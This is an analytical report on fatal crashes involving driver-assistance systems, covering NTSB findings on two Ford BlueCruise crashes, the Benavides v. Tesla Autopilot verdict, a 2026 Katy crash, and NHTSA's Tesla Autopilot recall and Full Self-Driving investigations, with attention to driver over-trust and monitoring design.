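The NTSB could not tell when the Genesis had moved over. If it hid the Elantra until three seconds before impact, the Ford's driver had about one second to react, less than many of the sober drivers on Volvo's test track needed. The agency concluded that she had an adequate opportunity to respond, but its argument relies partly on what a driver could have done at 45 mph. The evidence for speeding and drunkenness is therefore much stronger than the evidence that over-reliance was decisive.

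### Why neither car braked

Two of the Ford's systems could have slowed it, the cruise control and the emergency braking. But above 65 mph the cruise control ignores any vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. (According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), the cut-off is 62 mph. Both cars were well above either figure.)

The cut-off guards against false braking. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but is much worse at telling a stopped car from an overpass. If the software brakes on weak evidence, the car will often slow down for nothing and may be hit from behind. Requiring very strong evidence makes false braking less common, but the software will then miss some stopped cars. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but with the same sensors, Ford can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

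Speed makes the choice harder, because a faster car has to identify an obstacle from further away. If the cruise control brakes fairly gently, at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 220 feet to stop from 45 mph and about 610 feet from 75 mph. The module that recorded the Philadelphia crash registers vehicles ahead only within 492 feet.

Ford's position is easier to understand across its whole fleet. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers reached that distance in the autumn of 2026. If the software had braked falsely once every 10,000 miles, a made-up rate, drivers would have experienced 100,000 false brakings, or 50,000 for each of these two fatal crashes. Whether that would do more harm than good depends on how hard the cars brake and how closely other traffic is following. Ford's choice is at least defensible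 if the driver is watching for stopped vehicles.

The cut-off may not have decided the outcome in Philadelphia, though. The sensors tracked the moving car until 1.8 seconds before impact, then detected no vehicle ahead for more than a second. They registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, so until then the cruise control probably had no detection of it to ignore. A low-resolution picture from the car's forward camera, taken one second before impact, shows the Elantra about 100 feet away and what looks like a person beside it, but the software had not identified the obstacle as a threat.

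Emergency braking failed for a related reason. It acts only at the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and when the sensors registered the Elantra, the level was 0. Braking hard from that point would have reduced the speed by only about 7 mph. The collision warning has a lower threshold, but the software requested it only in the last 0.2 seconds, and the NTSB doesn't know whether it sounded. The car could not recognise pedestrians when driving above 50 mph, so its pedestrian braking could not protect the man standing in the road.

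There is no comparable record of what the sensors detected in San Antonio, because the module that should have stored it saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost electrical power, but the NTSB pointed out that its hazard lights were flashing afterwards. Data from another module show that emergency braking was on but had not requested any braking.

An owner would have struggled to learn any of this. The manual warns that emergency braking may work less well at night, especially for vehicles without tail lights. But it also states that the system can detect vehicles up to the Mach-E's maximum speed, and it does not mention the cruise control's cut-off. Test results would not have helped either. When Ford built these cars, American testers assessed automatic braking for a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, and European testers at up to about 50. The Mach-E did well in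 those tests, but these crashes happened at much higher speeds.

Complaints suggest that some owners did expect more. NHTSA reviewed 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents involving Mach-Es and other Fords with similar systems, and found a pattern of drivers saying the cruise control had failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle. They often wrote that this was unexpected and that they had to brake hard. People who complain are not typical of owners, and some of these incidents had nothing to do with the high-speed cut-off. Still, the reports are direct evidence of over-trust in one function of the car, and these drivers discovered their mistake only because they were watching the road.

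BlueCruise also allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, even though the cruise control would not respond to a stationary vehicle between 65 and 80 mph. Ford relied on the camera to make sure that drivers were watching the road.

### What the camera counted as attention

The Mach-E's five-second timer for looks away from the road has three weaknesses, and the two crashes exposed all of them.

A five-second delay before the alert is too long at the speed of the Philadelphia crash, 71 mph, or 104 feet per second. If a driver looks away just as the stopped cars come into view 524 feet ahead, the car travels about 521 feet before the alert, which leaves about 3 feet to stop.

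| | At 71 mph | At 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in feet per second | 104 | 66 |
| Time to cover 524 feet | 5.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Distance covered before the first alert | 521 feet | 330 feet |
| Distance left after the alert | 3 feet | 194 feet |
| Distance needed to stop, braking hard | 207 feet | 83 feet |

At 71 mph the driver would get the first alert at about the moment of impact. At 45 mph the driver would have 111 feet to spare, enough for about 1.7 seconds to react before braking. (In the real crash, the camera system registered the driver as looking ahead, so the timer was not running.)

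At 71 mph, an alert would have to come after about 1.5 seconds of looking away to be useful, if the driver needed another 1.5 seconds to react. A timer that short would also go off when drivers checked a mirror or read a road sign. Many would resent it or stop taking it seriously, so the monitoring system has its own trade-off between false alarms and misses.

The San Antonio crash exposed a different weakness in the five-second timer. With 1,300 feet of clear road, the timer leaves enough time to stop, but any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds resets it. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and keep repeating this, watching the road only 4 percent of the time without triggering an alert. In the last five seconds, the San Antonio driver's looks at the screen took up about four-fifths of the time, but none exceeded 1.6 seconds, well short of the limit.

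A shorter timer would therefore have helped only if it was shorter than 1.6 seconds. The software would have to add up his glances and, for example, alert a driver who had spent most of the last ten seconds looking away from the road. It would also have to check that a driver who looked up after an alert kept watching. In San Antonio, the alert eight seconds before impact got him to look up, but the software then allowed him to go back to the screen.

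The third weakness is that the software counts looking at a phone held above the steering wheel as looking at the road. Ford divided the driver's surroundings into zones and counted the windscreen as the road, and a phone held that high is in the same direction. The NTSB concluded that this would have allowed the Philadelphia driver to use her phone without an alert. Drivers can therefore avoid alerts by holding the phone higher, much as Tesla drivers learned to avoid them by nudging the wheel.

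Ford had not designed the camera system to detect drunkenness or drowsiness either. The Mach-E has a separate system that detects drowsiness from irregular steering, so it works only when the driver is steering. Switching on BlueCruise therefore removes one check on the driver's condition while making the driver's work more monotonous.

In the half minute before each crash, the camera did detect that the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. A steering-wheel sensor could not have detected this directly. But Ford's software treated each lapse as over once the driver looked ahead. Two long looks away within 21 seconds, as in San Antonio, might have justified slowing the car or ending hands-free mode.

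### The probable causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the Ford driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction, likely from the navigation system. It attributed this to over-reliance on the hands-free system and disengagement from driving. It also listed two contributing factors, which were that the Ford could not detect and respond to the stationary Honda, and that the Honda was stopped where it was, which may have been because its driver was drunk.

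For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB listed two causes: the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and then distraction, likely from a phone. It attributed the distraction to over-reliance on the automation and misuse of it. The driver's speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise.

That speed-limiting system is an optional form of cruise control that adjusts to the posted limit, but drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The map in the Philadelphia car still listed the old limit of 55 mph. If the car had used the map, this setting would have allowed 75 mph, faster than the driver was going. If the camera had read the work-zone signs, which take precedence over the map, the setting would have allowed 65 mph. The car did not record whether the system was on.

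The NTSB criticised the driver monitoring at length but did not name it in the probable cause of either crash, although it had done so at Mountain View. The omission is surprising for San Antonio, where the data show that the software accepted the same pattern of glances that the agency blamed for the crash.

### The recommendations

The NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations in letters to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford, and asked for replies within 90 days of April 14. Four concern the monitoring and design of the systems and bear directly on these crashes.

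The NTSB asked NHTSA to require, and Ford to build, driver monitoring that warns about short glances away from the road that add up over time, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and repeats its alerts often enough to keep drivers' eyes on the road. Warnings about repeated short glances fit the San Antonio crash closely. Detecting a phone in the driver's line of sight fits Philadelphia but is technically harder, because the software has to work out what the driver is looking at as well as the direction of the gaze. Neither change would guarantee that a driver who saw a stopped car would brake for it.

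The agency also asked Ford to make BlueCruise unavailable unless emergency braking is on, and to set tighter limits on speeding. Drivers should not be able to turn off a safeguard and keep the hands-free steering, but the first change would not have affected either crash, since emergency braking was on in both cars. A tighter limit on speeding could have made a large difference in Philadelphia. At 45 mph, the cruise control's cut-off would not have applied, emergency braking would have been more likely to work, and the driver would have had almost three more seconds to see the Elantra.

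The NTSB wanted the Department of Transportation to produce guidelines for all manufacturers, including maximum speeds based on what each system can do. Applied strictly, these limits could rule out hands-free driving above the speed at which a car no longer responds to stationary vehicles. Drivers on a 70 mph highway would then have to slow down or steer for themselves. The other two new recommendations, both to NHTSA, concern crash reporting and data recording.

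The NTSB also repeated its request that all new cars have equipment that detects drunk drivers and stops or limits the car. Congress had ordered a rule on this technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline. It planned to finish analysing public comments by November 2026 and gave no date for the rule itself. This is probably the most important recommendation for the Philadelphia crash, because the equipment would help whether or not the driver relied too much on BlueCruise.

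Better automatic braking may eventually prevent some of these crashes or make them less severe. Under a rule that NHTSA issued in 2024, new cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, by day and night. Between 62 and 90 mph they will have to brake, but the rule does not specify by how much. Most manufacturers must comply from September 2029. The NTSB calculated that if a car could just stop in time from 62 mph, a car that started braking at the same distance from 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to crash research that the NTSB cites, slowing from 74 to 39 mph before impact would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

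### Ford's reply and NHTSA's investigation

Before the NTSB's hearing, Ford called BlueCruise "a convenience feature designed in accordance with industry standards" (*NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes*, Claims Journal, 2026). Afterwards, it emphasised that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures (*NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, CarPro, 2026). It also pointed out that one of the drivers had been impaired and promised to consider the recommendations seriously (*NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight*, CBT News).

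Ford is right that nothing on either car had broken before the crash, although it remains unexplained why one module saved no data afterwards. But Ford's point is a weak defence, because the NTSB was criticising the design. Ford designed the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds and the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. A system can work as intended and still make a driver's inattention more likely or more dangerous.

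In December 2026 Ford presented a second generation of BlueCruise, which will first appear in an electric pickup called the Fathom. Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* describes a system that will drive from highway entrance to exit, handling merges and interchanges, and will later drive on ordinary streets. The driver will still have to supervise. More capable software may recognise more stopped cars, but drivers will then have fewer reminders that they need to watch for them.

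The NTSB's recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles. Only NHTSA could require changes to the estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024 with BlueCruise. It opened an investigation in April 2024 and moved it to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis, in January 2025. By then it had identified two other collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, neither fatal. In June 2025 it asked Ford for more information in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). Ford answered that August and later amended some of its answers.

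After the Williston crash, NHTSA treated emergency braking's failure to respond to a crossing truck as a design limit and found no defect. It plans to go further in the Ford investigation, testing the cars and also evaluating whether drivers can respond when a situation exceeds what the system can handle.

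## Key Largo, 2019: a driver who overrode the car, and a jury that split the blame

Both Fords were controlling their own speed when they hit stopped vehicles, but George McGee had his foot on the accelerator when his Tesla Model S crashed in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. The car was on Autopilot on a dark two-lane road when it ran a stop sign at 62 mph, left the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into a couple who had stopped to look at the stars. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with broken bones and a traumatic brain injury.

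Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla. Their case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, led to the first federal jury trial over Autopilot, according to Local 10's *Expert calls Tesla Autopilot ‘defective’ in Miami federal trial* (2025).

### What the accelerator switched off

Before the trial, the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) set out which facts the two sides accepted and which they disputed. The Tesla's cruise control would not go faster than 45 mph on a road like this one. McGee pressed the accelerator, never by more than 20 percent, and took the car up to 62 mph.

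Pressing the accelerator suspended the cruise control's speed cap and braking, while Autosteer kept steering. After six seconds, the car displays a message that the cruise control will not brake, and McGee's car displayed it 66 seconds before the crash. The two sides never agreed on whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alert or brake. Tesla later explained that these detections came from a "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and cannot operate the car. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert. By then the car was about 150 feet from the Tahoe, slightly too close to stop even if McGee had braked hard at once.

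The driver admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He could have started braking hard as late as nine seconds after it came into view and still stopped in time.

This was an omission error, but McGee himself had suspended one of the functions that might have slowed the car, and the car had alerted him that it was suspended.

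### What McGee expected the car to do

McGee testified that he thought the car would help him avoid collisions. "If there was a parked car, it would stop and not hit it," he said before the trial. At the trial he said, "I trusted the technology too much" (Michigan Public (2025)). None of the drivers in the other fatal crashes left such direct evidence of over-trust.

He also testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that stopping was his job. He drove the road every week and had stopped at this sign dozens of times, always by braking himself.

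So even if he was certain that the car would stop for a parked vehicle, he should have expected it to run the stop sign. On most nights there would have been no Tahoe beyond the sign, only the end of the road. His mistaken belief about obstacles therefore doesn't explain very well why he was looking at the floor as he approached the junction. More likely, he had lost track of how close it was. He told the emergency operator that he had "ended up missing the turn".

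The belief may have mattered indirectly, by making any long look away from the road seem safe. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, thought McGee had felt that if he dropped his phone, "My car's got it". Those were her words, and McGee never testified that he thought this.

McGee described these expectations under oath, when they also shifted some of the blame to Tesla. In the earlier statements to police that the order quotes, he mentioned the phone and the cruise control but didn't say that the car should have stopped. His testimony may still be true, but a record of his expectations from before the crash would be stronger evidence.

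### The case against Tesla

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to rely too much on Autopilot and then done too little to stop them. To make that argument, they did not have to show that McGee had driven well.

Their lead lawyer told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*). Before McGee bought his car, a Tesla commercial said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Elon Musk said that the radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and that the car would brake for it, most likely to a complete stop if Autosteer was on. McGee said he believed something very close to this.

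The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's remarks, though he had probably watched videos about the car, including one of people driving with no hands. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. Across a whole fleet, 7 percent would be a lot of drivers. Cummings conceded that she had no study showing that the name confused people, although NHTSA later called it misleading.

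The plaintiffs had a stronger argument about the road. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on Card Sound Road, which has curves, few lights and cars stopped along the side. The software had also allowed Autosteer on roads the manual excluded in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes.

Their best evidence was McGee's history with the car. In three months of ownership, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattentive driving, often twice within ten minutes. He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and using Autopilot again. On his last trip, he had received one lockout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have locked him out again. Tesla's systems had recorded all of this, but the company had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

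### Tesla's case

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) wrote that he had been speeding in the dark while talking on the phone, and that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

The company also argued that its design was normal or better for 2019, and Florida law requires a jury to judge a design by what engineers knew when the manufacturer built the product. More than 70 models had driver assistance that year. Only the Cadillac CT6, which had a hands-free system, restricted it to certain roads, and four models had cameras that monitored the driver. Emergency braking on all cars was designed for the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, while the Tahoe was off the road and side-on. Braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false braking.

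The plaintiffs' own experts conceded several points about the cause of the crash that helped Tesla. They agreed that people use phones in cars without Autopilot, that other drivers had run this stop sign without it, and that McGee might have been distracted anyway. One of them, Alan Moore, had never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have worked.

Tesla's argument about braking is strong, but its argument about monitoring is weaker. As proof that McGee was in control, Tesla emphasised that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. But for some of that time he was feeling around on the floor for his phone. The comparison with other cars also doesn't address the point about lockouts, because Tesla had already built a lockout and needed no camera or new technology to stop drivers from clearing it by shifting into Park.

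If a lockout had lasted for the whole trip, McGee would have had to steer for himself, but he might still have crashed. A driver going 62 mph who meant to stop gently at the junction, at 3 metres per second squared, would have started braking about 420 feet away, 4.6 seconds before reaching it. McGee had therefore probably lost track of the road for at least the last four or five seconds. Drivers who are steering do sometimes look away for that long, but at that speed it is harder to do without drifting out of the lane. Autosteer probably made the crash more likely, though nobody can say by how much.

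### The verdict and the appeal

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to a jury. She reasoned that McGee's careless driving did not necessarily make him solely to blame, especially since he had testified that he was relying on Autopilot to prevent a crash (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

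On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, but *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victims were not in the Tesla, according to *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* on the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog. This matters because Benavides and Angulo had never agreed to rely on Autopilot or had a chance to read its warnings.

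The jury valued the harm to Benavides's parents at $59 million and to Angulo at $70 million, a total of $129 million (Expert Institute). Tesla has to pay only its third of these amounts, or $19.5 million and $23.1 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are not reduced by the share of fault assigned to McGee, who was not a defendant. This brings Tesla's total to about $243 million.

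The 33 percent is a judgment about blame and doesn't measure how much over-trust contributed to the crash. The jurors could have reached it without believing McGee's account of his expectations, for example if they thought the lockouts were too weak.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the plaintiffs had prejudiced the jury with evidence about Musk's statements, other crashes and the company's handling of the car's data. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending.

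The punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages it has to pay, which would limit them to about $128 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the $200 million award would be well below it. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Tesla also relies on a 2025 ruling by a Florida appeals court, which refused to allow punitive damages in the lawsuit over the Delray Beach crash.

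The Washington Legal Foundation, a legal group that backs business, objects to the punitive damages in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That is a poor argument by itself, since punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and a company can behave very badly even if someone else behaved worse.

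### Katy, 2026: self-driving was on, and the driver floored the accelerator

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver, a 44-year-old man delivering food, told first responders that the car had been on "autopilot" (KPRC, 2026). At first, the crash looked like another case of a driver trusting a car too much.

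The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from July 15, confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system. He then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The street has a 30 mph limit and ends at a junction where drivers must turn right, but the car went straight on at more than 70 mph.

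The driver's statement that the system was on was accurate but misleading about what had happened. According to Electrek's account of the charging document, he held the accelerator to the floor for about six seconds and did not touch the brake in the final minute. Investigators found no mechanical fault, alcohol or drugs, and no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. He told paramedics that he had been changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and then "passed out".

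A driver can find a car too slow and still count on it to avoid a collision. McGee pressed the accelerator because he wanted to go faster than the car would, and he said he expected it to stop for a parked vehicle. Similarly, the Texas driver's phone contained searches such as "tesla fsd too timid" (Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash*), but these don't rule out that he trusted the system too much.

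The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that the finding cleared Tesla's software. That overstates the finding, because the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. The July report also doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal. He may have been impatient, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or fallen asleep with his foot on it. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family has sued him and Tesla.

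### What it would take to show over-trust

Investigators need more than one kind of evidence to attribute a crash to over-trust, because they have to show that the driver believed something false about the car, that this belief affected what the driver did, and that the driver would probably have avoided the crash without it.

| Evidence | What it can show | Key Largo | Katy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle logs | Which functions were on, and what the driver did with the pedals and wheel | Autosteer on, cruise control overridden, warning about braking displayed | Full Self-Driving engaged, then overridden with the accelerator at 100 percent |
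| Gaze data | Whether the driver was watching the road | None, but the driver admitted looking down | None in the NTSB's preliminary report |
| Earlier behaviour | Whether the driver habitually left the watching to the car | 23 lockouts in three months | Searches about the system being too timid |
| Stated expectations | What the driver believed the car would do | It would stop for a parked car but not for a stop sign | None reported beyond the claim that the system was on |

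By this standard, there is very good evidence of over-reliance at Key Largo and fair evidence of over-trust in the car's braking. The evidence linking that over-trust to the crash is weaker because of the stop sign. In Katy, the published evidence doesn't establish over-trust.

Drivers' statements about what they expected the car to do are most useful if they date from before the crash, as Walter Huang's text message about Autopilot did in the Mountain View case. After a crash, investigators can at least ask drivers about their expectations before showing them the logs. The question should also be specific. McGee gave opposite answers about parked cars and stop signs, and asking him only whether he trusted Autopilot would have missed both.

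It would also help to know how McGee drove with Autopilot off. If he looked at his phone just as often then, the habit was his own and Autopilot only made it easier to keep up. We can't tell from the 23 lockouts, because the car counted them only when Autopilot was on.

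## The Autopilot recall and the inquiries into Full Self-Driving

Investigators can seldom tell from one crash whether the driver over-trusted the car, but a pattern across hundreds of similar crashes can show whether a design lets drivers stop watching the road. NHTSA looked for such a pattern in Teslas, and its investigation, EA22-002, led to the recall of nearly every Tesla on American roads. The agency has since opened two investigations into Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

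### From 956 crashes to 467

The investigation grew out of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. In the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see those vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2022). The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reported that in 11 of the crashes, drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert before the final minute, and four of those gave none at all.

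NHTSA then widened the search to 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), agency staff studied 446 of these in depth, using onboard video and stored data, and relied mainly on Tesla's reports for the other 510.

NHTSA excluded about half of the 956 crashes, leaving 467. In 377 of the excluded crashes, the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. Another 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, and NHTSA classed the remaining 37 as "other".

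| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver cancelled the steering, apparently without noticing | 111 | 0 |

Fourteen people died in the 211 frontal crashes. NHTSA also reports 49 injuries, but in its table that number covers only the 143 frontal crashes from the in-depth study, so the total for all 211 is probably higher.

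For 109 of those 143 crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes (54 percent), the driver had at least five seconds to react. At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 metres in that time and needs about 61 metres to stop if it brakes hard. The driver could have waited three seconds before braking and still stopped in time, but with only two seconds there would have been no time to react.

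In 82 percent of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver either never braked or braked only in the last second before impact.

These look like omission errors on a large scale, but NHTSA had no comparison group, so late braking doesn't prove that Autopilot caused the inattention. It is more telling that these drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, because this means the checks failed to detect the inattention, whatever its cause.

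One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the one in Williston. In July 2023, a Tesla Model Y hit the side of a truck turning across a highway in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

In the 111 crashes with cancelled steering, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, but the cruise control kept the car at speed. In the in-depth study, 43 of 55 such cars crashed within five seconds. Like the Airbus crew near Strasbourg, these drivers were wrong about which functions were on, which is neither an omission nor a commission error. Tesla's attention check may have contributed, because drivers had to turn the wheel slightly to satisfy it, and turning the wheel too far switched Autosteer off.

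### The gap between expectations and abilities

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), this gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the agency had accepted that Tesla had dealt with foreseeable misuse.

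NHTSA attributed the gap to a mismatch in Autopilot's design. The system did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on, but it checked the driver's attention only weakly. When a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Other carmakers' systems allowed the adjustment and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", since competitors used words such as "assist" or "team".

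This is the closest a regulator has come to blaming over-trust for a whole class of crashes. But NHTSA's two closing documents report no measurement of what drivers believed. The agency inferred drivers' expectations from the crashes, the name "Autopilot" and its own tests of the cars. Drivers who knew Autopilot's limits but had got used to not watching would have left much the same data. The finding that the controls were too weak is better supported, because it holds whether drivers over-trusted Autopilot or knew its limits.

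### What the recall changed

Tesla filed the recall on December 12, 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars and consisted of a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the update's five parts.

| Problem | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering without noticing | A setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With it on, overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers can switch it on or off at will |
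| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | Autopilot still works on these roads |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later altered its sensitivity |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on the cabin camera | No effect on drivers who keep satisfying the checks |
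| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Two of the changes are relevant to earlier crashes. Closer monitoring after activation addresses what may have happened at Delray Beach, where the driver crashed ten seconds after switching on Autosteer. The suspension would very probably have kept George McGee from using Autopilot for some of the three months in which the system locked him out 23 times. But Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, a restriction the NTSB had urged since the Williston crash.

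### Whether the recall worked

NHTSA opened a follow-up investigation on the day it closed the first. By May 2024 it had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five cases of cancelled steering. Those 20 crashes occurred in less than five months, compared with 216 of the same three types between August 2022 and August 2023, or about 18 a month. The lower rate may not reflect an improvement, because the count of 20 was preliminary and the update did not reach every car at once.

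The agency's test drivers also compared cars before and after the recall update while the cabin camera was covered. They found no difference in when the warnings began.

Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy" (Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*). The week-long suspension was more than a token change, but making the remedy for cancelled steering optional is hard to defend. A driver who doesn't notice that the automatic steering has switched off is unlikely to have looked for a setting that addresses the problem.

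By the end of 2025 Tesla had installed the update on 98.8 percent of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure whether the update prevents crashes. NHTSA had asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a comparison of crash rates, but the agency does not appear to have announced a conclusion.

### Cameras that lose sight of the road

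Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, changes lanes and makes turns on city streets as well as highways. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added software meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust was impairing the cameras and to warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not recognise the poor visibility, did not warn the driver until immediately before impact, or both. In some further crashes that Tesla disclosed, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars,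 according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). As part of the analysis, NHTSA (2026) planned to examine six more recent incidents.

In these conditions, two failures can lead to an omission error. The cameras miss the vehicle ahead, and the software doesn't warn the driver because it doesn't detect that the cameras can't see. The second failure matters because a driver who sees fog still can't tell how well the cameras cope with it. Someone who knows that the car gives a warning when its vision is poor may reasonably take the absence of a warning to mean that the cameras can see well enough.

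Some made-up numbers show how misleading that silence can be. Suppose the cameras are badly impaired on one foggy drive in five, and the driver believes that the software detects 80 percent of these cases and never gives a false warning. If the car is silent, the driver should put the chance that the cameras are impaired at

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5 percent.

If the software really detects only 30 percent of cases, the chance is

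(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15 percent.

The driver's reasoning is sound, but the risk is three times what they think. They over-trust the warning rather than the car's driving, and even a driver who has modest expectations of the car in fog could make this mistake.

In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to reduce false alarms, and NHTSA asked separately about its efforts to do so. But a driver who isn't looking at the screen is unlikely to notice a silent yellow message.

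Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began working on better detection the next day. The company concluded that the improved software might have affected three of the nine crashes. In 2025 Tesla said that a new way of processing the camera signal eliminates the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

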